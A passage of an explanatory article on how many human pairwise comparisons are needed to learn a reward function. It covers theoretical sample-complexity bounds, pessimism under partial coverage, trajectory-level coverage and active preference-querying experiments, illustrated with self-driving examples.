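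A feature is any measurable property of a trajectory, such as its delay or its clearance from a cyclist. If $\phi(\tau)$ lists the $d$ features of a trajectory and $w$ lists how many points each one is worth, the reward is

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau) = w_1 \phi_1(\tau) + \dots + w_d \phi_d(\tau)$$

The engineer knows the features and has to learn the weights.

### Chosen questions and perfect answers

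With two features, each comparison can halve the range of possible values for their relative weight. Suppose each second of delay subtracts one point, and each metre of clearance adds an unknown number of points between 0 and 32. The engineer asks whether a rater would accept eight more seconds of delay for another half metre of clearance. That trade breaks even at 16 points per metre, so a yes means the true value is above 16 and a no means it is below. The next question breaks even in the middle of the remaining range, at 24 after a yes or 8 after a no. After five answers, the range is one point wide.

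With $d$ features, each possible set of weights is a point in $d$-dimensional space. For a pair of trajectories $A$ and $B$, let $x = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$. A rater who never errs prefers $A$ exactly when $w \cdot x > 0$. The weights with $w \cdot x = 0$ form a flat surface (a line with two features, a plane with three), and the rater's answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. Doubling every weight changes no answer, so only the ratios matter, which leaves $d - 1$ numbers to find. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) fixes the scale by making the weights add up to one. With three features, the possible weights then fill a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line.

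A well-chosen question cuts the remaining set roughly in half. Narrowing one number to a share $\varepsilon$ of its original range takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings, so narrowing all of them takes about

$$(d - 1)\,\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

With $d = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is $6 \times 4.32 \approx 26$. Counting gives the same result. Dividing each of six ranges into 20 parts makes $20^6$, or 64 million, cells. Twenty-six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 67 million cells, but 25 can distinguish only 34 million, so no choice of questions can guarantee this precision with fewer than 26.

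Ge and colleagues prove that a binary search along one dimension at a time comes close to this number. They assume the engineer can construct a pair of trajectories with any difference in features, but a real car can't always drive those trajectories. The engineer can choose from existing pairs instead. Balcan and Long (2012) prove in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* that this also takes only about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers, from a pool of about $d/\varepsilon$ unlabelled pairs. Their proof requires the feature differences to be spread smoothly, for example along a bell curve.

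### Random questions and noisy answers

An engineer who picks pairs at random wastes most of the questions. Once the remaining range has shrunk to 5% of its original width, only about one random question in twenty has its break-even point inside that range, and the answers to the other nineteen are already certain. The number of comparisons therefore grows like $d/\varepsilon$, which is 140 in the same case. Balcan and Long prove that no method of learning from random pairs can beat this rate.

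With less convenient data, even perfect answers may never be enough. Ge and colleagues describe pairs in which one option is better on every feature. Everyone picks that option whatever their weights are, so the weights can't be inferred from the answers.

People's answers are also noisy. In the Bradley-Terry model, the weights determine the probability of each answer, and the only way to estimate a probability is to average many answers. For an evenly balanced question, 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 10,000 give 0.5, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the answers. After $n$ comparisons, each weight contributes a squared error of roughly $1/n$, which makes $d/n$ in total. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2$ gives

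$$n \approx \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

or 2,800 comparisons for $d = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This leaves out the constants. If each feature typically differs by one unit within a pair and most questions are close to even, the constant is 4 and the number becomes 11,200. Lopsided questions raise it further.

| Questions and answers | Rate | $d = 7$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $d = 7$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $d = 70$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
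|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, perfect | $(d-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | 26 | 40 | 298 |
| Random, perfect | $d/\varepsilon$ | 140 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Random, noisy | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,800 | 70,000 | 28,000 |

The rows define precision slightly differently, so only the rough sizes of their numbers are comparable. Here, asking random questions multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 5, and noise multiplies it by another 20.

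Even when the questions are chosen carefully, Bradley-Terry noise increases the number of comparisons needed. As the search approaches the true weights, its questions compare options that are almost equally good, and people answer those almost at random. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take the majority answer. In the seven-feature case, the options in the final questions differ by about 0.02 points, so only 50.5% of answers favour the better one. Their formula then gives roughly 38,000 repetitions. If people were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, it would give about 380.

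The number of comparisons needed depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. Balcan and Long show that if raters make mistakes at the same fixed rate on every question, chosen questions still need only about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers. This advantage disappears when answers become less reliable near a tie, as they do under Bradley-Terry, where their bound is again roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Active querying can still save many comparisons in practice by avoiding questions with obvious answers, but theory doesn't guarantee that 26 will be enough.

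A precision of 0.05 may not be good enough either. In the earlier cyclist example, valuing clearance at 10 or at 20 points per metre led to opposite decisions, but those two sets of weights are only 0.05 apart when each is scaled to length one. The distance also depends on the units, and measuring clearance in tenths of a metre would increase it to 0.32. An engineer therefore has to choose the precision by checking which decisions an error of that size would change.

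Waymo's published ratings imply at most 1,437 comparisons. By the same formula, with seven features and constants left out, that many noisy comparisons would determine the weights to within about 0.07, which is too coarse to separate the two cyclist settings. This limit applies to learning the weights, not to adjusting a policy as Poutine's training did.

### The Zhu, Jordan and Jiao bound

The best-known form of the $d/\varepsilon^2$ result comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit the weights with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

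$$\|\hat{w} - w^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\hat{w}$, $w^*$ | The fitted weights and the true weights |
| $d$ | The number of features |
| $n$ | The number of comparisons |
| $\delta$ | The chance that the guarantee fails |
| $\Sigma$ | The average of $x x^\top$ over the labelled pairs, where $x$ is the difference in features within a pair |
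| $L$, $B$ | The greatest allowed lengths of the feature vector and the weight vector, so no reward exceeds $LB$ in size |
| $\gamma$ | $1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB})$, the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of $LB$ |
| $C$ | A fixed constant, which the paper doesn't calculate |

The left-hand side, $\sqrt{(\hat{w} - w^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat{w} - w^*)}$, is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that raters saw. This form of the bound requires pairs that vary in every feature. When they don't, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which adds $\lambda B^2$ under the square root on the right-hand side.

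An engineer cares more about policy regret, meaning how much true reward the trained policy loses against the best available one. Zhu and colleagues bound this too, for a policy that they choose by a cautious rule explained below:

$$\text{regret} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}} \cdot \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar{\phi}^* - v)\big\|$$

Here $\bar{\phi}^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The number of comparisons required, $n$, grows in proportion to $d$, and halving the regret takes four times as many. With $d = 7$, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only about doubles $n$. However, high confidence that the average regret is small does not limit the chance of a crash.

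The bound depends on the reward range through $\gamma$, because the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate from nearly unanimous answers. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 for $LB = 1$, 91 for $LB = 2$ and 22,600 for $LB = 5$. Rewards add up over a trajectory, so longer clips widen the range, and a reward function that includes serious crashes needs a wide range even for short clips. This exponential growth may come partly from the method of proof. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which rises with $\sqrt{d/n}$ and coverage as the upper bound does but doesn't include $\gamma$.

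The last factor expresses *coverage* mathematically. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ stretches the directions in which the labelled pairs vary little. Suppose the best policy leaves 0.7 metres more clearance than the reference and takes one second longer. If the labelled pairs typically differ by 0.7 metres and one second, independently of each other, the factor is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$. If they typically differ by only 0.1 metres and one second, it is $\sqrt{7^2 + 1^2} \approx 7.1$, five times as large, and the same guarantee requires 25 times as many comparisons. If no pair differs in clearance, the factor is infinite and no number of comparisons is enough.

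Regret in this bound is also an average over scenes. Losing 1,000 points in one scene out of 10,000 adds only 0.1 to it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value from every starting state. That is closer to what people mean by a safe car, but it requires data about every state.

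### Why partial coverage calls for pessimism

A greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest fitted reward, can fail however many comparisons are used to fit that reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four actions in which the policy's average regret stays at 0.1 or more for every number of comparisons above one.

In the cyclist example, suppose raters have compared passing wide with waiting 500 times, but have seen the car drive onto the far verge only once, and the rater who saw it happened to like it. The reward model may then score the verge highest. Another 500 comparisons between passing wide and waiting would make the reward model more accurate on average, but the car would still drive onto the verge.

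A *pessimistic* policy avoids this by judging each option by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the answers. For a policy $\pi$ with average features $\bar{\phi}_\pi$, Zhu and colleagues maximise

$$\hat{w} \cdot (\bar{\phi}_\pi - v) - f \cdot \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar{\phi}_\pi - v)\big\|$$

where $f$ is the bound on the error in the weights. The penalty is small for well-covered behaviour and large for behaviour that raters hardly ever saw. If passing wide has an estimated reward of 3 and a penalty of 0.1, and the verge has an estimated reward of 4 and a penalty of 2, the policy passes wide.

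In the four-action case, the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each sample size. The error in the fitted weights fell as the number of comparisons grew, but only the pessimistic policy improved. They see their result as a justification for the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting policy.

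Pessimism about the reward does not necessarily produce cautious driving. If the labelled trajectories contain many close passes and hardly any emergency stops, pessimistic training will penalise emergency stops because their reward is uncertain. The guarantee holds only relative to policies the data cover, so training may pass over a safer policy outside the data.

### Whole trajectories are harder to cover than single steps

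People usually judge a whole manoeuvre, and their answer doesn't show which part they liked. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this raises the coverage requirement when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, the system observes a reward at every step and needs data that cover each state and action the best policy would use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard measure of coverage as the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state and action to how often they appear in the data. No algorithm can guarantee to beat the policy that collected the data if this ratio is infinite, but a large enough dataset is sufficient if it is finite.

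When raters compare whole trajectories, a finite ratio at every step isn't enough. Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist can pull out early or late and then pull back in early or late. The dataset compares only two manoeuvres, "out early, back late" and "out late, back early", and raters split evenly between them. Every individual choice appears in half of the trajectories. But the even split is equally consistent with early being better both times and with late being better both times. The best manoeuvre is "early, early" in the first case and "late, late" in the second, and more answers to the same question wouldn't show which is true. Zhan and colleagues prove that there are cases like this in which regret stays high however many comparisons the dataset contains.

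The data therefore have to cover combinations of choices, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the best policy makes a choice at each step that the data contain half the time, the ratio is 2 for one step and $2^5 = 32$ for five. A five-second trajectory with ten decisions a second has 50 steps, so the ratio is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

These are worst cases, in which the reward could be any function of the trajectory. If it depends on only a few features, such as total delay and smallest clearance, labels on one trajectory can be informative about a very different one, and the coverage factor may be far smaller. Zhan and colleagues account for this with a coefficient defined as the largest ratio, across candidate rewards, of a reward's error on the target policy to its error on the labelled pairs. A few hundred comparisons can then support a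 guarantee, but only if the engineer has chosen the right features.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between single actions, such as braking now or braking in a second. For these, the data must cover states and actions rather than whole trajectories. The rater's task is harder, though, because the theory assumes that the rater judges each action by everything that would follow if the car drove perfectly afterwards.

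*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a new algorithm for this setting but still assumes bounded trajectory coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies judgements that aren't a simple sum over the steps, and warns that learning from them may be statistically intractable. Safety judgements can easily be of this kind, since a passenger may judge a ten-minute drive by its most frightening second.

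### What can lower the number

Learning the order of the options is easier than learning the exact weights. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) draws on an earlier result that the number of comparisons needed to learn the order depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the true reward gap between two options, because an error in the fitted reward changes their order only if it exceeds the gap. The other is how well the comparisons connect the options. If raters compare passing wide with waiting, and squeezing through with following closely, but never compare across those pairs, the data can't rank all four without shared features. Large margins help explain how a small preference dataset can improve a policy, since many useful corrections are between clearly different options.

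Sparsity can reduce the number further. An engineer may measure hundreds of features without knowing which of them people care about. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only $k$ of the $d$ features matter, the best achievable squared error falls from about $d/n$ to about

$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

With 1,000 features and a precision of 0.05, the ordinary rate gives 400,000 comparisons. If only seven features matter, the sparse rate gives about 14,000. An engineer who already knew which seven mattered would need 2,800, about a fifth as many.

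The method that attains this rate has to try every possible set of seven features, about $2 \times 10^{17}$ in all. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that it does nearly as well if the labelled pairs vary in suitable ways, needing about 19,000 comparisons here. Without that condition, their guarantee is much weaker and requires nearly 8 million. They tested the approach on synthetic data and language-model preferences, not on driving.

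Sparsity also doesn't fix poor coverage, because Yao and colleagues measure the error over the labelled pairs. If a feature matters only in dangerous scenes and hardly varies in those pairs, the sparsity penalty may push its weight to zero.

Whether a method can benefit from sparsity depends on what it learns. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a task with two successive choices in which the reward for the first depends on only a few features. A separate reward model can exploit this, but DPO must learn the probability of the first choice directly. That probability also depends on what follows, so DPO has a more complicated pattern to learn and needs more comparisons. The task involves language-model tokens, but some driving models also generate a trajectory one position at a time.

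### What breaks for neural networks

Most current reward models are neural networks, and $d$ no longer measures how hard they are to train. Using the 3 billion parameters of Poutine's network as $d$ in $d/\varepsilon^2$ gives more than a trillion comparisons, but networks of that size clearly learn something from far fewer. This is because many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour, and earlier training has already ruled out many others.

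Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating everything except the network's last layer as a fixed list of features. But engineers often train the earlier layers too, so the features change as the network learns. Zhan and colleagues replace $d$ with the logarithm of a *bracketing number*, which roughly counts how many meaningfully different patterns of preference a class of reward functions can produce. For weighted sums, this is $d$ again, apart from logarithmic factors. For large networks, a value small enough to be useful is hard to calculate. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves regret bounds for deep networks, which improve when people's preferences are clear. To use such a bound, an engineer has to know how clear the preferences are in the scenes that matter.

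The bounds from Zhu and colleagues and from Zhan and colleagues assume that the true reward is one the model can represent. If it isn't, more data can't remove the resulting error. Suppose people value clearance from cyclists at 10 points per metre on slow roads and 20 on fast ones, but the model has only one weight for clearance. If most of the comparisons come from slow roads, that weight ends up near 10, and the car passes too close to cyclists on fast roads even after a million comparisons. A neural network could represent the difference, but it might miss some other interaction that nobody thought to check.

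*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret when the model class does not contain the true reward function. One part of the bound comes from the limited number of labels, and the other from this mismatch. If the closest available reward function is within a fixed error of the truth for every trajectory, the mismatch part is only about the size of that error. But engineers can usually measure only the average error on labelled data, and a small average error is a much weaker guarantee.

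A reward model can have a low average error and still badly overrate the trajectory that an optimised policy will choose. Suppose a model scores 10,000 possible trajectories whose true rewards lie between 0 and 3. It is within 0.1 points for all but one of them, a drive along the verge, which it overrates by 5 points. The root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward will choose the verge, because its predicted reward is at least 5 and no other trajectory's is above 3.1.

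For a weighted sum, engineers can at least use the matrix $\Sigma$ to see that the verge is poorly covered. Zhu and colleagues note that their pessimistic method may not carry over directly to a neural network, and suggest approximations such as the KL penalty. If engineers instead keep collecting comparisons during training, the number they need depends on how much the policy changes.

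## How many comparisons have experiments needed?

Researchers have learned usable rewards for simulated cars from 20 to 150 answers per person, using four to seven hand-written features. Neural reward models, which have to find their own features, have usually needed hundreds or thousands of answers. These researchers used different standards for what counted as enough, and none tested a car on a public road.

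### Choosing the next question

*Active querying* means choosing the next comparison so that its answer is as informative as possible. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied it to simulated driving, and later driving studies build on their method. The program keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible set of weights, and narrows it with each answer:

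1. It starts with a broad belief. Storing a probability for every point is impossible, so the program works with random samples from the belief, 1,000 of them in Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.
2. It assembles candidate pairs of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 500,000 pairs at random.
3. It scores every pair by how much the answer is likely to narrow the belief.
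4. A person compares the two trajectories in the best pair.
5. The program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and returns to step 3.

Suppose again that each second of delay costs one point, and that each metre of clearance from a cyclist is worth $w$ points, where $w$ is 5, 10 or 20, all equally likely at first. A rater compares a close pass with one that leaves 0.2 metres more room and takes two seconds longer. The wider pass is better by $0.2w - 2$ points, which is −1, 0 or 2, and the Bradley-Terry model converts each difference into a probability that the rater prefers the wider pass.

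| Points per metre | Belief before | Chance of choosing the wider pass | Belief if the rater chooses it | Belief if the rater chooses the close pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 27% | 16% | 54% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 30% | 37% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 53% | 9% |

One answer changes the belief a fair amount but rules out none of the three weights, because a rater with any of them could have given either answer.

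Two formulas for step 3 are common. Sadigh and colleagues use *volume removal*, which measures how much probability the update takes away before rescaling. The person's answer isn't known in advance, so Bıyık and Sadigh score a pair by the less helpful of the two answers:

$$\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)]\,\big\}$$

The other formula is *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. With $a$ for the answer, it is

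$$\sum_{a} \mathbb{E}_w\left[P(a \mid w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid w)}{\mathbb{E}_{w'}[P(a \mid w')]}\right]$$

Applied to three possible questions about the cyclist, the formulas disagree:

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m more room for 2 more seconds | 0.45 | 0.20 bits |
| 0.7 m more room for 1 more second | 0.03 | 0.04 bits |
| Two identical passes | 0.50 | 0 bits |

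Both methods give the second question a low score, since nearly everyone would choose the wider pass. But volume removal gives its highest score to a question comparing two identical passes. Every rater answers that question at random, so each answer halves the probability of all the weights, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) switched to information gain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* because earlier work had found cases where volume removal fails.

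Even the best of these questions yields 0.20 bits of information, a fifth of the one-bit maximum for a comparison. Real experiments therefore need more than the 26 answers that theory gives for seven features and perfect raters.

### Four driving features and ten people

Sadigh and colleagues' program built each pair of trajectories from scratch instead of choosing from a fixed list. It searched for the actions, in traffic with other moving vehicles, that would make the answer most informative. In simulated driving, this method reached the desired reward faster than choosing questions without regard to the program's current belief about the reward, and faster than choosing among ready-made questions. They then repeated the experiment with real people.

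In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, building each question this way took 79 seconds, so a person answering 150 questions would spend 3.3 hours waiting. They reduced the time to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes in all, by sampling the candidate pairs in advance and preparing ten questions at a time.

The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so Bıyık and Sadigh start with the 200 best and repeatedly discard the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten remain. Questions in a batch can't be chosen using the answers to others in the same batch. Their proof does not rule out that batches of ten need ten times as many questions as asking one at a time. In a simulation with noisy answers, learning was slower with batches than with single questions, but faster than with random ones.

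Ten people then answered 150 questions each about a simulated car. The reward had four features: staying in the lane, speed, keeping a straight heading and avoiding collisions. The weights learned from their answers were similar for most people. Bıyık and Sadigh watched the car drive with rewards learned from different numbers of answers and judged that 70 answers were enough for "safe and sensible driving". But they had fixed the car's speed so that it could only steer, which meant that a reward with too much weight on speed and too little on avoiding collisions could not make it drive too fast.

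The same ten people also answered 150 questions about a robot that tosses an object towards one of two baskets. The reward for this task also had four features, but it took about 100 answers to get reasonable results. Some people couldn't decide how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the estimates of their reward weights stayed uncertain.

Two of the ten drivers had unusual views on collisions. One preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and was willing to accept them to keep up speed. After 150 answers, the estimates of both drivers' weights were still uncertain. More questions would reduce the uncertainty, but a car that followed those weights exactly would accept some collisions.

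Biyik and colleagues later tested batches on a larger scale, with a program answering the questions instead of people. They generated 100 random sets of true weights for each task, and the program answered without error. It answered 60 questions in tasks with three or four features, including driving, and 90 in a moon-landing game with six. A new method of choosing batches performed best in every task except the moon landing. It scores each batch as a whole, using a determinant. For two equally informative questions with similarity $s$, the determinant is proportional to $1 - s^2$, so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99.

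The trajectories in these questions came from random actions, and hardly any would have been good driving. That doesn't matter for learning the weights, as long as the features vary enough between trajectories. Biyik and colleagues measured success mainly by the alignment between the learned and true weights. Because that measure has known drawbacks, they also checked how well each learned reward predicted answers to new questions.

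### Asking for a reason

Raters usually know why they prefer one way of driving to another. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked raters, for each comparison, which feature was most responsible for their preference. The driving reward had seven features: closeness to the lane's centre, closeness to the road's edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and not reversing.

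With seven possible answers, the second question can carry up to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. Basu and colleagues assume that the chance of naming a feature rises with its weight times the difference between the two trajectories:

$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f |\Delta\phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w_i |\Delta\phi_i|}}$$

Here $\Delta\phi_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify the main reason. If one pass is faster and the other leaves more room, the choice itself shows the reason. But if the preferred pass leaves more room, keeps closer to the lane's centre and holds a straighter heading, only the answer to the second question shows which of these mattered.

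In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, adding a second question about the reason for each choice made the learned reward more accurate, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. In a pilot with a few real people, it also seemed to help them choose the better trajectory. When two trajectories differed by one point of reward, Basu and colleagues' estimates imply that people chose the better one 83% of the time without the second question and 99.6% with it. One likely cause is that, with the second question, the program picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

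In the main study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with reasons. Basu and colleagues learned one reward function from each set and showed every student how a car would drive under each in ten new scenes. The students chose the car trained with reasons 74% of the time.

This is good evidence that reasons help, although ten students is a small sample and the result only ranks one reward against another. Twenty comparisons without reasons carry at most 20 bits, too few to determine seven weights to within 5% even with perfect answers, while 20 with reasons could carry up to 76 bits. The two sets also took different amounts of effort, so they shouldn't count as the same amount of data.

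Every trajectory in the questions was optimal for one of 19 "plausible" reward functions. Basu and colleagues had already removed reward functions that, for example, encouraged the car to crash. The students were therefore mostly choosing between driving styles that the researchers considered reasonable.

Letting people skip the second question improved accuracy further. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the program assigned 60% probability after 40 questions to weights close to the truth when the simulated raters had to give a reason every time, and 80% when they could answer "I don't know". But when Basu and colleagues also made the program allow for skipped questions in its planning, the figure fell to 23%. They had no firm explanation beyond a bad interaction with volume removal.

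### Asking only what would change the behaviour

Learning the exact weights can waste questions, because the car may drive identically whether a metre of clearance is worth 30 points or 40. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose questions that settle only the differences that matter for a purpose the engineer specifies, such as ranking trajectories correctly.

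Ellis and colleagues' method uses a function $f(R_w, R_{w'})$ that measures how far two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. For each candidate question, the program simulates both answers, updates the belief for each and draws pairs of reward functions from it. It then picks the question expected to give the highest average agreement between pairs. Once all the plausible rewards rank the trajectories identically, more questions bring no benefit, even if the weights are still uncertain. Ellis and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, but not on driving. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

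For a car, the choice of trajectories used to measure agreement is critical. In a sample of ordinary drives, the penalty for a collision changes almost no rankings, so questions about it would score low under Ellis and colleagues' method. A method based on information gain would still try to reduce uncertainty about the penalty. Ellis and colleagues' method could do better, but only if the engineer includes enough dangerous scenes in the sample.

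An earlier method by Wilde and co-workers looks for two plausible rewards whose best trajectories differ, and asks about the pair for which acting on the wrong reward would lose the most points. In the earlier example of a car that must squeeze past a cyclist or wait ten seconds, waiting loses 3 points if clearance is worth 10 points per metre, and squeezing through loses 4 if it is worth 20. The total regret is the sum of these losses, 7, so the question is useful. On an open road the wide pass is best under both rewards, so the regret is zero and there is no need to ask. The program must find the best trajectory for each reward it considers, which is often difficult.

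Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, reduced the number of questions to about eight by training driving policies in advance. These policies covered many combinations of preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance, and were trained with rewards the researchers had written themselves. They then needed a new user's answers only to find which of these preferences fitted that user.

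Their program asks the passenger during the drive, and only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Suppose the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, and its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 points to an impatient passenger and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8 respectively. Without an answer, either action is worth 6 points on average. With a reliable answer, the car can pick the better action for its passenger, which is worth 9 on average, so the question is worth 3 points. The car asks if that value exceeds a threshold.

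Twenty-two people tried this in a highway simulator. The program asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 8.8 for one that asked at random times and 10.3 for one that asked whenever it was uncertain. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was 8% away from their preference, compared with 11% and 15% for the other two programs. Among those who cared most about their lane, the car stayed in their preferred lane 56% of the time, only slightly more than with the other programs. Eight two-way answers can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, which is enough to choose from a library of driving styles but not to build one. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

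### When the shape of the reward is unknown

A weighted sum can't represent a preference for driving at about 50 km/h, because it always favours going either faster or slower, depending on the sign of the weight on speed. An engineer can fix this by adding a feature for the distance from 50 km/h, but only after realising that people prefer that speed.

A *Gaussian process* doesn't require choosing a shape for the reward function. The only assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The model estimates both the reward and its uncertainty at every point. An answer about a pass with 1.0 metres of clearance changes the estimate a lot at 1.1 metres but hardly at all at 3 metres. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) combines this model with active querying.

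This flexibility can require many more answers as features are added. With a weighted sum, one answer about clearance helps the program estimate the preference for every clearance. If an answer to a Gaussian process is informative across only a fifth of each feature's range, two features give $5^2 = 25$ regions to learn about, four give 625 and seven give 78,125. Smoother preferences and well-chosen questions reduce the number of answers needed, but the method works best for problems with few features. Refitting the model after each answer also takes a lot of computation, which Biyik and colleagues give as another reason to ask in batches.

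Another option is to keep the hand-written features and add one computed by a small neural network, which is trained on the same answers. Researchers have tried this on the driving problem that Sadigh and colleagues introduced. The extra feature could capture, for example, that people mind a car close beside them more than one the same distance ahead. The network has less to learn than one that must learn the whole reward from camera images, because the basic features are already provided.

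Researchers have tuned exoskeletons, powered frames that move a person's legs, with few comparisons. Maegan Tucker and co-workers had volunteers walk with one set of gait parameters, such as step length, then with another, and say which felt better. Their algorithm, CoSpar, also lets the wearer suggest a change, such as longer steps. It models comfort with a Gaussian process and concentrates on gaits that might be the best, without trying to learn the whole reward accurately. Each comparison requires another walk, so the experiments use only tens of trials per person.

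This works partly because a wearer can feel within a minute whether a gait is comfortable. Passengers can judge a car's braking the same way, but they can't feel whether the car would hit a child once in a million kilometres.

### Neural reward models

A neural reward model takes in positions, joint angles or images and must learn which aspects of them people care about. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons of clips for each of their standard simulated robot tasks, and the resulting policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. For Atari games, where the model saw only the screen, they collected 5,500 comparisons per game, and the policies usually did worse than ones trained on the game's own score.

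Agents also learned behaviours that had no written reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, given in less than an hour. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the car learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300 answers.

Later methods reduced these numbers, mostly by making better use of other data. PEBBLE, a 2021 method from Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, lets the robot explore before anyone answers a question, so the first clips already show varied behaviour. It also rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. With PEBBLE, the same kind of simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 50 human answers. In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh introduced few-shot preference learning, which trains the reward model on related tasks and then adapts it to the new one. They reported needing 20 times less feedback on simulated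 manipulation tasks, not counting the data from the related tasks.

A robot that fails at a simulated backflip can try again, so we can learn little from these tasks about preventing accidents. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. Three people compared pairs of two-second clips from CARLA, a driving simulator, and chose left, right or "cannot tell". They completed 2,000 comparisons in about 10 hours. Assuming the 10 hours is their combined time, each answer took about 18 seconds if 2,000 is the total for all three, or about 6 seconds if each person answered 2,000. The faster pace is close to that of Christiano and colleagues' raters.

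The researchers trained a neural reward model on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss and added its output to a hand-written reward. The written part subtracted 100 points for a collision and 1 point for standing still, and rewarded a good following distance. The policy controlled only the accelerator and brake. It faced two situations, a car ahead that brakes suddenly every few seconds and a left turn through traffic that doesn't give way. Zhuang and colleagues trained each policy five times and tested it in a different simulated town:

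| Training | Driving score, sudden braking | Driving score, left turn | Infraction score, sudden braking | Infraction score, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the human answers | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning with the human answers | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

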